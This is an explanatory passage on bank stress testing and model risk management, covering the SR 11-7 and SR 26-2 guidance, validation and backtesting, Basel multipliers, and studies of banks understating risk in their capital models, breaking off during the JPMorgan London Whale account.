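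Even a severe recession may not show whether a stress test judged banks correctly. In April 2020, during the pandemic, US unemployment reached 14.8%, far above the 10% peak in that year's stress test scenario. The large banks survived easily, but the government was sending money to households and businesses, and lenders were letting borrowers postpone their payments. As a result, far fewer people defaulted than would normally be expected at that level of unemployment. The pandemic therefore did not show whether the banks had enough capital for an ordinary recession with 10% unemployment.

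A successful test also changes the outcome it is supposed to predict. If supervisors find that a bank would fail and make it raise $10 billion, the bank may survive a recession that would have destroyed it. An observer who compared the original warning with the bank's survival would count a false alarm. A bank may also take more risk because it passed, and fail as a result.

Failures are somewhat easier to learn from, because investigators can identify which assumptions were wrong. But the Federal Reserve cautioned that it is hard to tell how much managers, rules, supervisors and bad luck each contributed to a single event like SVB's collapse.

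### Early warning or preparation?

Few if any stress tests of whole banking systems revealed serious weaknesses before the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009). In August 2008, for example, International Monetary Fund staff reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

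Alfaro and Drehmann ran simple stress tests for a large sample of past banking crises and compared the results with what happened. Unless the economy was already weak before the crisis, the vast majority of scenarios based on past data were not severe enough. The models also performed poorly because relationships that held in normal times tended to break down in crises. OFHEO's model is a clear example, since a fourfold difference in risk became sixteenfold.

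Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, conclude that macro stress tests are poorly suited to finding weaknesses in calm times. They argue that during a financial boom, house prices are high, few borrowers default and banks make good profits, so models fitted to recent data project small losses just as the danger is growing. Banks then appear strongest shortly before a crisis. The models also tend to leave out how trouble spreads, for example when one bank's forced sales lower the value of another's assets.

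The same researchers think that a well-designed test can be quite effective once a crisis has begun, because supervisors then know much more about what is going wrong and governments are more willing to pay to fix it. The 2009 US test and the 2011 Irish test both fit this description. But in calmer times, supervisors may treat a pass as evidence that no crisis is coming and do less to prevent one.

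Defenders of regular testing can reply that its purpose is to prepare banks for bad times, whether or not anyone sees them coming. In 2009 the Federal Reserve described its estimates as a "what-if" exercise. If the economy did worse than expected, the banks would have enough capital, and if it did better, they would have more than they needed. The Fed now assumes a larger rise in unemployment when the economy is doing well, which partly answers Borio and colleagues because it does not rely on officials recognising a boom.

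This is a good defence of a test whose scenario never happens, but it does not excuse a model that gives the wrong loss for the scenario it has. Even without foreseeing the housing crash, OFHEO could have discovered that its model was too optimistic by comparing the forecasts with actual defaults. The model had consistently underpredicted defaults since the test began, though the errors were fairly small from 2002 to 2006.

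## What are banks expected to do before relying on a model?

Since 2011, US supervisors have asked banks to look for errors like OFHEO's in their own models and to give the people who find them enough power to get them fixed. The Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out these expectations in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the accompanying Fed letter.

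On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is shorter and less demanding. SR 11-7 still explains in more detail how a bank can control its models, and SR 26-2 keeps many of its ideas.

### What counts as a model

Under SR 11-7, a model is a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions "to process input data into quantitative estimates". Its input component supplies data and assumptions, its processing component does the calculation, and its reporting component turns the result into information managers can use. The Fed's calculation of loan losses fits this definition, and so does a spreadsheet that predicts how many customers will repay early.

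A model's inputs can be opinions. Suppose five loan officers each give a company a score from 1 to 10, and a formula turns the average into a probability of default. This counts as a model because the result is a number, even though nobody collected any data. A bank therefore can't avoid scrutiny by replacing its data with experts' guesses. If the officers only called the company "weak", they would not be using a model, but the agencies wanted a rigorous control process for such judgements too.

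### Error and misuse

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. A model can be wrong because of bad data, an unsuitable theory, a coding mistake, or a shortcut taken to make a hard calculation manageable.

A correct model can do as much damage as an incorrect one if it is used for the wrong purpose. For example, a bank might build a model from the records of borrowers who made a 20% down payment on their homes. The model predicts their defaults well, so the bank starts using it for borrowers who made no down payment. Although the model contains no mistake, it could greatly underestimate defaults among the new borrowers. Misuse can also happen without anyone deciding on it. If rivals lure away the bank's safest customers, the model is then predicting the behaviour of a riskier group than its builders studied.

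The agencies wanted developers to start with a clear statement of the model's purpose and to find out where it stops working. They also recommended giving decision-makers a range of results to avoid "spurious precision".

### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which means critical analysis of a model by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get it changed. If the bank in the earlier deposit example assumes that its deposits will last five years, although three would be more realistic, its reviewers need the competence to notice the problem, an incentive to report it and enough influence to get the assumption changed.

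A reviewer who has no incentive to object may notice a problem and keep quiet. She might work for the manager who chose the bank's bonds, or her bonus might depend on this year's profit. The agencies recommended separating reviewers from developers and tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews.

If the reviewer lacks competence, she won't notice the problem. She could confirm that the code applies the five-year assumption correctly and that every form is signed, yet know too little about depositors to question the assumption itself. SR 11-7 asked for reviewers who understood the business as well as the mathematics.

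A bank can ignore even an excellent report if the reviewer lacks influence. The agencies wanted reviewers to have explicit authority and the support of senior managers. They suggested that one sign of influence is a record of models that the bank changed after a review. This is better evidence than an organisation chart, though a bank could pad the record with trivial changes.

A model's users can also challenge it, but they tend to complain about results that hurt them and accept results that help. Barr fears the same problem on a larger scale, with banks commenting only on stress test models that are too harsh. Users can also mistake luck for accuracy. If a lending model has made money for three years, they may conclude that it works when the profits came from a good economy.

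Under SR 11-7, the business unit that uses a model is responsible for its performance, and separate control staff arrange the reviews and can restrict the model's use. Internal auditors check whether this system works but don't redo the reviews. The board of directors is ultimately responsible.

None of this works automatically. SR 11-7 was in force when Silicon Valley Bank changed its deposit assumptions.

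### Validation

Validation means checking a model's design, workings and results, with some independence from the people who built it. SR 11-7 divided it into evaluating conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To evaluate conceptual soundness, a validator checks whether the model's design makes sense. She reads the documentation, questions the choice of data and variables, and compares the method with alternatives. She also does a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. In the deposit example, shortening the assumed life from five years to three more than doubles the bank's loss, which shows that the bank needs strong evidence for its choice.

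In ongoing monitoring, staff check that the model still works as customers, products and markets change. They confirm that the data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They compare the model with other models, which is called benchmarking. They also track overrides, cases where people ignore the model's answer. If loan officers often approve companies that the model rejects, and those companies nearly always repay, the officers know something the model leaves out.

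Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Its best-known form is backtesting, which makes this comparison over a period the developers did not use to build the model and usually counts how often results fall outside the predicted range. The next section works through the arithmetic.

Developers often set aside some of their data, build the model from the rest, and test how well it predicts the part they set aside. SR 11-7 treated this as useful but not as a substitute for backtesting. For example, if OFHEO had set aside a random fifth of its loans from 1979 to 1997, its model would probably have predicted their defaults quite well, because those borrowers lived through the same conditions as the others. The test would not have shown how well the model would predict defaults in 2007.

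Backtesting is slow when a model predicts years ahead. A bank that forecasts defaults over nine quarters has to wait more than two years for its first complete result. The agencies still wanted banks to do the full test, and to track early warning measures in the meantime, such as the number of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months.

SR 11-7 recommended that banks test the old and new versions of an adjusted model against the same outcomes. If the new version does no better, the bank should probably keep working on it. Silicon Valley Bank could have run its model with both the old and new deposit assumptions and compared each version's predictions with what customers did as rates rose.

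Banks had to review every model at least once a year. The review could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still good enough. The agencies considered ongoing checks especially important in good times, when loss estimates can become too optimistic.

### An entry in the model inventory

A bank can't check a model that its managers have forgotten about. SR 11-7 therefore asked banks to keep a model inventory, a firm-wide register of models in use, under development or recently retired. At the invented bank from the stress test example, the entry for company loans might look like this:

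| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | CL-4, company loan defaults |
| Purpose | Estimate the share of borrowers who default during a specified recession |
| Products | Loans of more than $5 million to US companies, except property developers |
| Use | Yearly stress test and capital plan |
| Restrictions | Not for approving individual loans; not for scenarios with unemployment above 12% |
| Inputs | Borrowers' accounts; the bank's default records for 2001–2022; economic forecasts from model EC-1 |
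| Output | Default rate for each industry, for use in loss model CL-9 |
| Owner | R. Osei, company lending |
| Developer and validator | L. Brandt; M. Ito |
| Last update | March 2024 |
| Condition | Working, but predicted too few restaurant defaults in 2023 |
| Validation | Completed June 2024; next due June 2025 |
| Expected to remain valid until | June 2026 |
| Exceptions to policy | Only two years of restaurant data, although bank policy requires five; new restaurant loans limited to $2bn until the next validation |
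| Related versions | CL-4b, for loans of $5 million or less |

The unemployment restriction could easily become a problem, because unemployment in the Fed's scenario can exceed 12% if it starts high. The bank would then need the model in conditions outside the range in which Ito trusts it. Anyone who reads the entry can see this in advance and prepare an alternative.

CL-4b has its own entry because it needs its own validation. It may use the same equations as CL-4, but a small company is more likely than a large one to fail because its owner falls ill or it loses one big customer, so good predictions for large companies are weak evidence about small ones. The cross-reference is also useful because a mistake in the shared equations would affect both versions.

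The list of inputs helps the bank find risks that span several models. Suppose EC-1 forecasts house prices that are too high. By searching the inventory for EC-1, the bank might find that its models of mortgages, property loans and small-business loans all depend on it. Their errors would then all go in the same direction. SR 11-7 told banks to consider this combined risk, and the Government Accountability Office later told the Fed to do the same for its own stress test models.

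### Models whose code the bank can't see

Banks buy many of their models, and the vendors often keep the code secret. SR 11-7 applied the same principles to these models as to models built in-house, but said that banks would have to check them differently.

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores small companies by their risk of default. The bank should ask the vendor how it built the model, which borrowers' data it used, what its tests found and where the model works badly. The bank can also score 1,000 of its own past borrowers and compare the scores with which of them defaulted. It can change one detail at a time, such as a company's age, to see whether the score changes sensibly, and compare the scores with those from another vendor's model.

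The bank can do all of this without seeing the code. But the comparison with past borrowers is much less convincing if the vendor used the same loans to build the model, so the bank needs to know where the data came from. Sensitivity analysis that changes one detail at a time may also miss a strange result that appears only when three details change together.

The agencies wanted banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to have a plan in case the vendor went out of business or stopped supporting the model.

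### When validation isn't possible

SR 11-7 distinguished between a model that had failed a check and one that the bank could not check properly. If a validator found serious faults, the bank was supposed to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until someone fixed the faults. If nobody could fix them within the model's basic design, the bank was supposed to reject the model.

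Sometimes a bank lacked the data for a proper check, especially when a product was new. It could still use the model, but it had to document which checks were missing, tell the model's users and senior managers, and add other controls to make up for the uncertainty. The accompanying letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), suggests adjusting the model's output, restricting its use or relying on other models.

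A hypothetical bank starts offering households loans for home batteries, for which no default history exists. Its model predicts that borrowers will default on 2% of the money lent, and the bank expects to recover half of that amount. The bank limits total lending to $500 million, compares the prediction with one based on car loans, and checks after three months how many borrowers have missed a payment.

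If the model is right, the bank loses $500 million × 2% × 50% = $5 million. If the true default rate is 10%, it loses $25 million. Without the limit, a bank with $10 billion of these loans would lose $500 million at that rate. The limit makes the loss from a wrong prediction much smaller, though it doesn't make the prediction more accurate. The bank can raise the limit as it learns how borrowers behave.

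This seems a sensible compromise, because a rule against all unvalidated models would stop banks from offering anything new, or push them to make the same decisions by instinct. But the agencies left banks to decide how much uncertainty is too much. They wanted temporary exceptions to come with a timetable for finishing the validation, but a timetable is little help if the necessary data will take twenty years to accumulate.

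### Why an extreme figure may not be cautious

SR 11-7 warned that when a bank distrusts its model, using one of the model's worst results may not be conservative, because the model may also be wrong about how bad the worst outcomes could be.

Suppose a model predicts average losses of $10 billion a year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $2 billion. If losses follow a bell curve, they exceed $14.7 billion in only one year out of a hundred, so the bank prepares for losses of $14.7 billion. But the developers used data from calm years, and the true standard deviation is $5 billion. Losses will then exceed $14.7 billion in about one year out of six.

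An assumption can also be cautious for one question and too optimistic for another. If a bank assumes that its deposits will last three years instead of five, it will project a larger loss when interest rates rise, but also a larger gain when they fall.

The agencies wanted banks to define and measure their conservatism, for example with sensitivity analysis, and to justify it to the model's users. They also allowed banks to hold extra capital against model risk. They warned that conservatism could become an excuse for not improving a model, and that users may start ignoring results they consider exaggerated.

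### What changed in 2026

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, joined the Fed and the OCC in issuing SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) differs from SR 11-7 on these points:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Almost any method that produces quantitative estimates | Only "complex" methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories |
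| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30bn in assets |
| Harm | Financial loss, poor decisions, damaged reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set frequency |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Use before validation | When data or other limits prevent validation, or under a temporary exception | Also when there is an urgent business need |
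| Vendor models | Includes a plan for losing the vendor | Doesn't mention such a plan |
| Departures from the guidance | No explicit statement | No supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside its scope |

The new guidance still includes effective challenge but leaves out the advice on reviewers' pay. It also keeps the principle that banks should consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. It doesn't repeat the warning about extreme results.

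SR 26-2 gives banks a clearer way to decide which models deserve the most attention. They consider a model's exposure (how much its output affects business decisions) together with its purpose. A model that a bank uses to meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one it uses for something else. A bank may only need to identify an unimportant model and watch for changes that would make it important.

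The change on supervisory criticism is probably the most significant. SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure how supervisors would treat non-compliance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks now have an explicit assurance that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more careful, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. All three agencies can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

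Suppose an examiner finds that a bank hasn't compared its mortgage model with actual defaults in three years. Under SR 11-7, she could cite this as a weakness. Now she has to argue that it is unsafe, which is difficult in a boom, when few borrowers default and the bank is profitable. The guidance may therefore now be weakest when the flaws in a model like OFHEO's go unnoticed.

### The case for the change and the objections

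The agencies said SR 26-2 reflected fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. They wanted each bank's controls to match its risks. The OCC presented the change as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

This could also improve safety by freeing reviewers to examine the models that matter. If a bank has 1,000 models and each yearly review takes one person two weeks, the reviews occupy about 40 people full-time. If 800 of the models are simple spreadsheets, about 32 of those people are reviewing spreadsheets when they could be examining the other 200 models.

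But simple tools can still be risky. In SR 11-7, the agencies described spreadsheets and similar tools that users build themselves as "particularly prone to model risk". SR 26-2 excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic but still covers complex models built in spreadsheets. The next section describes how spreadsheets contributed to a multibillion-dollar loss at JPMorgan Chase.

The exclusion of generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, has attracted more criticism. The agencies excluded these systems as "novel and rapidly evolving", yet SR 11-7 treated novelty as a reason for extra controls, as in the battery loan example. The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover whatever the guidance leaves out, so the exclusion doesn't permit a bank to do nothing. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley,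 2026) makes the same point.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 suited traditional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing their careful use. But it objects that the agencies removed the old framework without providing another. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents pass work to one another, it is less clear who is responsible for a mistake that starts with one agent and grows as others build on it. The article reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation.

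Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. By contrast, Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to act. In October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, saying the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

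The agencies adopted SR 26-2, like SR 11-7, without first asking for public comments. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the request was still only planned. The agencies had apparently not issued it by early December.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners on AI, which it calls "super intelligence", using the Trump administration's term. The OCC suggests judging a system mainly by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight. A simple rule-based program that can make payments could therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 would exclude the payment program if it was not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

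The framework also treats some principles of model risk management as useful for generative AI, with adjustments for systems that can answer the same question differently each time or that a vendor keeps updating. It lists topics an examiner may want to ask about, but it doesn't set expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

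### Britain and Canada

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, published its own five principles in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. The principles, set out in *SS1/23* (2023), cover banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. An article from the trade body UK Finance reports that Bank of England officials said the principles apply to all the models at those banks, not only the ones used to calculate capital.

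Canada has gone in the opposite direction from the United States. Its new *Guideline E-23*, issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers and trust companies as well as banks. It explicitly covers AI and machine learning. When companies asked for a narrower definition of a model, OSFI replied that it had kept the definition "intentionally broad".

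According to a summary by DWW, the previous Canadian guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, while the new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results". A chatbot that writes a paragraph about a borrower would count as a model in Canada, but it would have met the 2011 American definition only if it also produced a number.

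## What happens when a bank's own model sets its capital requirement?

Under SR 11-7 and its successor, a bank decides what to do about a model that predicts badly. For some models, though, supervisors have set a penalty. A bank may use its own model to calculate part of its capital requirement, but the requirement goes up if the bank's trading losses exceed the model's predictions too often.

Supervisors let banks use their own models because the alternative was crude. Under the international rules of 1988, a loan to almost any company had a risk weight of 100%, whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore lend to riskier companies, charge them more interest and hold no extra capital. Banks' own models could be used to distinguish between these companies, but a bank that uses its own model also saves money whenever the model's estimate is too low.

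### Counting the bad days

Value-at-risk is a model's estimate of the trading loss that a bank will not exceed on a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $20 million, the bank should lose more than $20 million on only one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not measure how much more the bank might lose on that day.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for banks, set out a test for these models in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A bank must compare its trading result with its value-at-risk for each of the past 250 trading days, or about a year. A day when the loss exceeds the value-at-risk counts as an exception.

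An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but luck can easily make it four or none. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of any particular number k is:

> chance of exactly k exceptions = (number of ways to choose k days out of 250) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5%. The chances of zero to five exceptions add up to 95.88%, so an accurate model will have six or more in about one year out of 24.

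An inaccurate model can be lucky too. Suppose a bank's model is supposed to cover 99% of days but really covers 97%. It will average 7.5 exceptions a year, and in some years it will have only three or four. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for different cut-offs:

| Reject the model at | Accurate models rejected | Models covering 98% accepted | Models covering 97% accepted | Models covering 95% accepted |
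|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A supervisor who rejects models with seven or more exceptions will rarely reject an accurate one, but will accept 37.5% of the models that cover only 97% of days. Lowering the threshold to five would catch more of these inaccurate models, but would also reject more than one in ten accurate ones.

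If trading results follow a bell curve, a model that covers 97% of days instead of 99% gives a value-at-risk about a fifth too low, so the bank holds about a fifth too little capital.

More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a supervisor who rejected models at 19 exceptions would make either mistake less than 2% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank may have changed both its model and what it trades. A developer that simulates elections would have far less data, since a country that votes every four years would take 1,000 years to hold 250 national elections.

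### Three zones and a multiplier

Because no single cut-off works well, the Committee created three zones. Green means that the result gives no reason to doubt the model, yellow means that the model may be inaccurate, and red means that it almost certainly is. The zone and the number of exceptions determine a multiplier, which the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* has since revised:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the current standard |
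|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow (now called amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank multiplies this number by its ten-day value-at-risk, which is roughly 3.2 times the one-day figure. A bank with a one-day value-at-risk of $20 million has a ten-day figure of about $63 million, so it needs $190 million of capital in the green zone, $215 million after five exceptions and $253 million in the red zone.

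The current multipliers are half as large, but they apply to the average loss on the very worst days, which is larger than value-at-risk. The penalties have barely changed as a proportion of the multiplier. Five exceptions still raise it by 13%, and ten by a third.

The Committee chose the increases to make up for the model's apparent error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's loss estimate covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses follow a bell curve, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so correcting the error means raising the original multiplier of 3 by 14%, or roughly 0.4.

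In the yellow zone, the 1996 framework requires a bank to show that its model is sound to avoid the increase. The bank can reasonably cite a sudden jump in market volatility, which nearly every model would miss, but not its own systems' failure to include a foreign office's positions. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic.

The Federal Reserve raised JPMorgan's multiplier to 3.5 in 2025, after the bank's third successive cluster of exceptions. The two most recent exceptions, during the market turmoil over President Trump's tariffs, were losses totaling $188 million. According to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*, bankers blamed the volatility and pointed out that the rules fix the multiplier in advance. They may be right that the model was reasonable, but the fixed rule let the Fed impose the penalty without first proving otherwise.

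The test has weaknesses that better statistics wouldn't fix. It counts a loss $1 above the limit the same as a loss $1 billion above it, although the Committee advised supervisors to consider the size too. Steady fee income can also hide trading losses. The current standard therefore requires banks to also calculate the profit or loss they would have had if their positions had stayed the same since the previous evening, and uses whichever of the two series has more exceptions.

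The multiplier is also too small to deter a large understatement. Suppose the bank above reports a value-at-risk of $10 million instead of $20 million. If its results follow a bell curve, it will have about 30 exceptions a year, far into the red zone. With a multiplier of 4, it still needs only $126 million of capital, a third less than if it had reported $20 million and stayed in the green zone. The only deterrent is the supervisor's power to stop the bank from using its model.

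### Banks that are short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined whether 16 large American, Canadian and European banks understated their risk in figures published between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54, so their models appeared very accurate.

Exceptions were far more frequent during the financial crisis than on average. The banks had 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. UBS had 25 in its worst quarter. The models overstated risk in calm markets and greatly understated it during the crisis, so a supervisor who checked them in 2006 would have found no cause for concern.

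A crisis can cause exceptions even at a bank that reports its risk honestly, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation relative to its assets, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, which is more than twice the usual number. Greater risk-taking alone cannot explain this, because an accurate model would have reported a higher value-at-risk for a riskier portfolio.

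A bank that is short of capital benefits most from a low capital requirement today. The penalty for understating risk comes months later, if at all, and by then the bank may find it easier to raise money.

But the weaker banks may simply have had worse models when the crisis came. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring more scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank with five already faces both, so it has less reason to avoid another. Model quality is unlikely to change abruptly between four and five exceptions, yet banks just above the border had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

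This is fairly persuasive evidence that incentives affected the figures, although most of the exceptions came from a single crisis. It also suggests that the zones have an awkward side effect, since a bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose from another exception.

### German loans

Since 2007, large banks in many countries have been able to use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default, which a formula converts into risk weights. A bank can check its trading model every day, but it has to wait a year for each result when it checks a model that predicts loan defaults.

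*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied how these estimates changed once they affected capital requirements. German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not yet for others. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 used the new approach.

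Some companies had loans from two banks that each estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but the estimate affected the capital requirement for only one of the loans. The two estimates should have been similar because they were for the same company. Between 2008 and 2012, the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. For a typical borrower, the lower estimates reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

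The researchers also compared the estimates with actual defaults. They divided the loans under the new approach into four equal groups, from the apparently safest to the riskiest:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the bank's estimates | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
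| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Under the capital formula, a small change in estimated default risk changes the requirement most for safe borrowers, so a bank can lower its requirement most by making a fairly safe company look extremely safe. The errors were largest in that group. Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

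The period included a recession, when almost any model would have predicted too few defaults. But the same banks' estimates were about right, or slightly too high, for loans where the estimates did not affect their capital. Banks with less capital also estimated a lower default risk for the same company than banks with more capital did.

Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. Suppose five banks assess a company whose true chance of default is 1%, and their honest estimates range from 0.6% to 1.4%. The most optimistic bank will probably offer the cheapest loan and win the business, so the estimate that ends up in the data is 0.6%. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but they doubt that it explains the whole gap, because banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates (8.8% on average, compared with 7.9%). If the banks had believed their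 estimates, they would normally have charged less. However, the researchers could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the sample.

The extra optimism was in loans made after the rules changed. The banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. The optimism about new loans may have arisen without anyone altering the approved model, for example if loan officers left out unfavourable impressions of a company's managers.

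A supervisor looking at one portfolio could easily miss this. If 200 companies have an estimated default chance of 0.06% and a true chance of 0.53%, then in about one year out of three none of them will default, and the estimate will look fine. The researchers could see the pattern because they had data from all 45 banks.

### American loans

Large companies often borrow from a group of banks that each provide part of the same loan. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used US supervisors' data on nearly 15,000 of these loans between 2010 and 2013. It compared 15 banks' estimates of the borrower's probability of default with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter.

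One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with lower capital ratios tended to give lower estimates. The estimates of a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by as much as a percentage point across a loan portfolio, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third.

Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they followed individual banks over time, so it can't be explained by banks with little capital always having been more willing to take risks. The pattern was even stronger among banks that had arranged a new loan themselves. Those banks were less free to pick only the loans they liked, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from low-capital banks being more selective about which loans they join. The effect was also larger for loans to private companies, about which there is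 less public information to contradict a bank's estimate.

The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on their loans. This suggests that the banks set those rates using information they left out of the figures they gave to supervisors.

Plosser and Santos compared the banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so they cannot show which bank was right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period in which the estimates did not officially count. The German study did compare estimates with actual defaults, and the two studies together make a stronger case than either does alone.

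The bias may also spread between departments. *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting* found that banks reported lower risk weights for their loans when their trading risk was higher, especially if they had little capital to spare. A supervisor who examines loan models and trading models separately would have trouble seeing this.

### Giving every bank the same portfolio

Supervisors can also invent a portfolio and ask many banks to calculate its risk. The assets are identical, so any difference in the answers comes from the models or from the rules the banks follow.

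In one of two exercises whose results the Basel Committee published in 2013, 15 banks calculated the capital they would need for the same set of made-up trading portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, their answers ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Some of the gap arose because supervisors had imposed higher multipliers on certain banks, but much of it came from modelling choices, such as how many years of price history to use.

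In the other exercise, 32 banks estimated the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The Committee calculated how much each bank's capital ratio would have changed, starting from 10%, if the bank had used the median estimates. The ratio would have moved up or down by about 2 percentage points for the most extreme banks, and by less than 1 point for most banks.

These differences can arise without anyone cheating. A bank whose home market had a property crash has more defaults in its data, and a bank with a good debt-recovery department loses less when a borrower defaults. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large US banks gave widely different estimates for the same loans. Only a few of the banks gave default estimates that were consistently high or low, so most of the disagreement looked more like noise than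 bias.

The Committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights for loans and similar assets came from differences in the assets themselves, so a bank with a low average may simply have safer borrowers.

Some disagreement between models is useful because it guards against the monoculture that the Fed's staff warned about. So a correlation between low risk estimates and low capital is more worrying than disagreement alone. Plosser and Santos found this correlation for the probability of default, which depends on the borrower and should be the same for every bank. They didn't find it for loss given default, where banks have legitimate reasons to differ. Honest differences in skill or data would not easily explain why the correlation appears in the first estimate but not the second.

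If a regulator gave several AI developers the same simulated town and the same chatbot, it could measure how much their results differ because of their methods. To tell bias from noise, it would also need a measure of which developers gain from a low estimate of the chatbot's influence, similar to the capital ratios used for banks.

### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, about $350 billion. Traders in its London branch also bet on whether companies would default, using contracts called credit derivatives. These bets began losing money in early 2012, and the bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. Newspapers called the trader with the largest positions the "London Whale".

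The bank used value-at-risk to limit how much risk each unit could take. In January 2012, the London positions pushed both the unit and the whole bank over their limits. The unit was developing a new value-at-risk model that would produce a lower figure, and senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit while they waited for it. The bank had also told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets.

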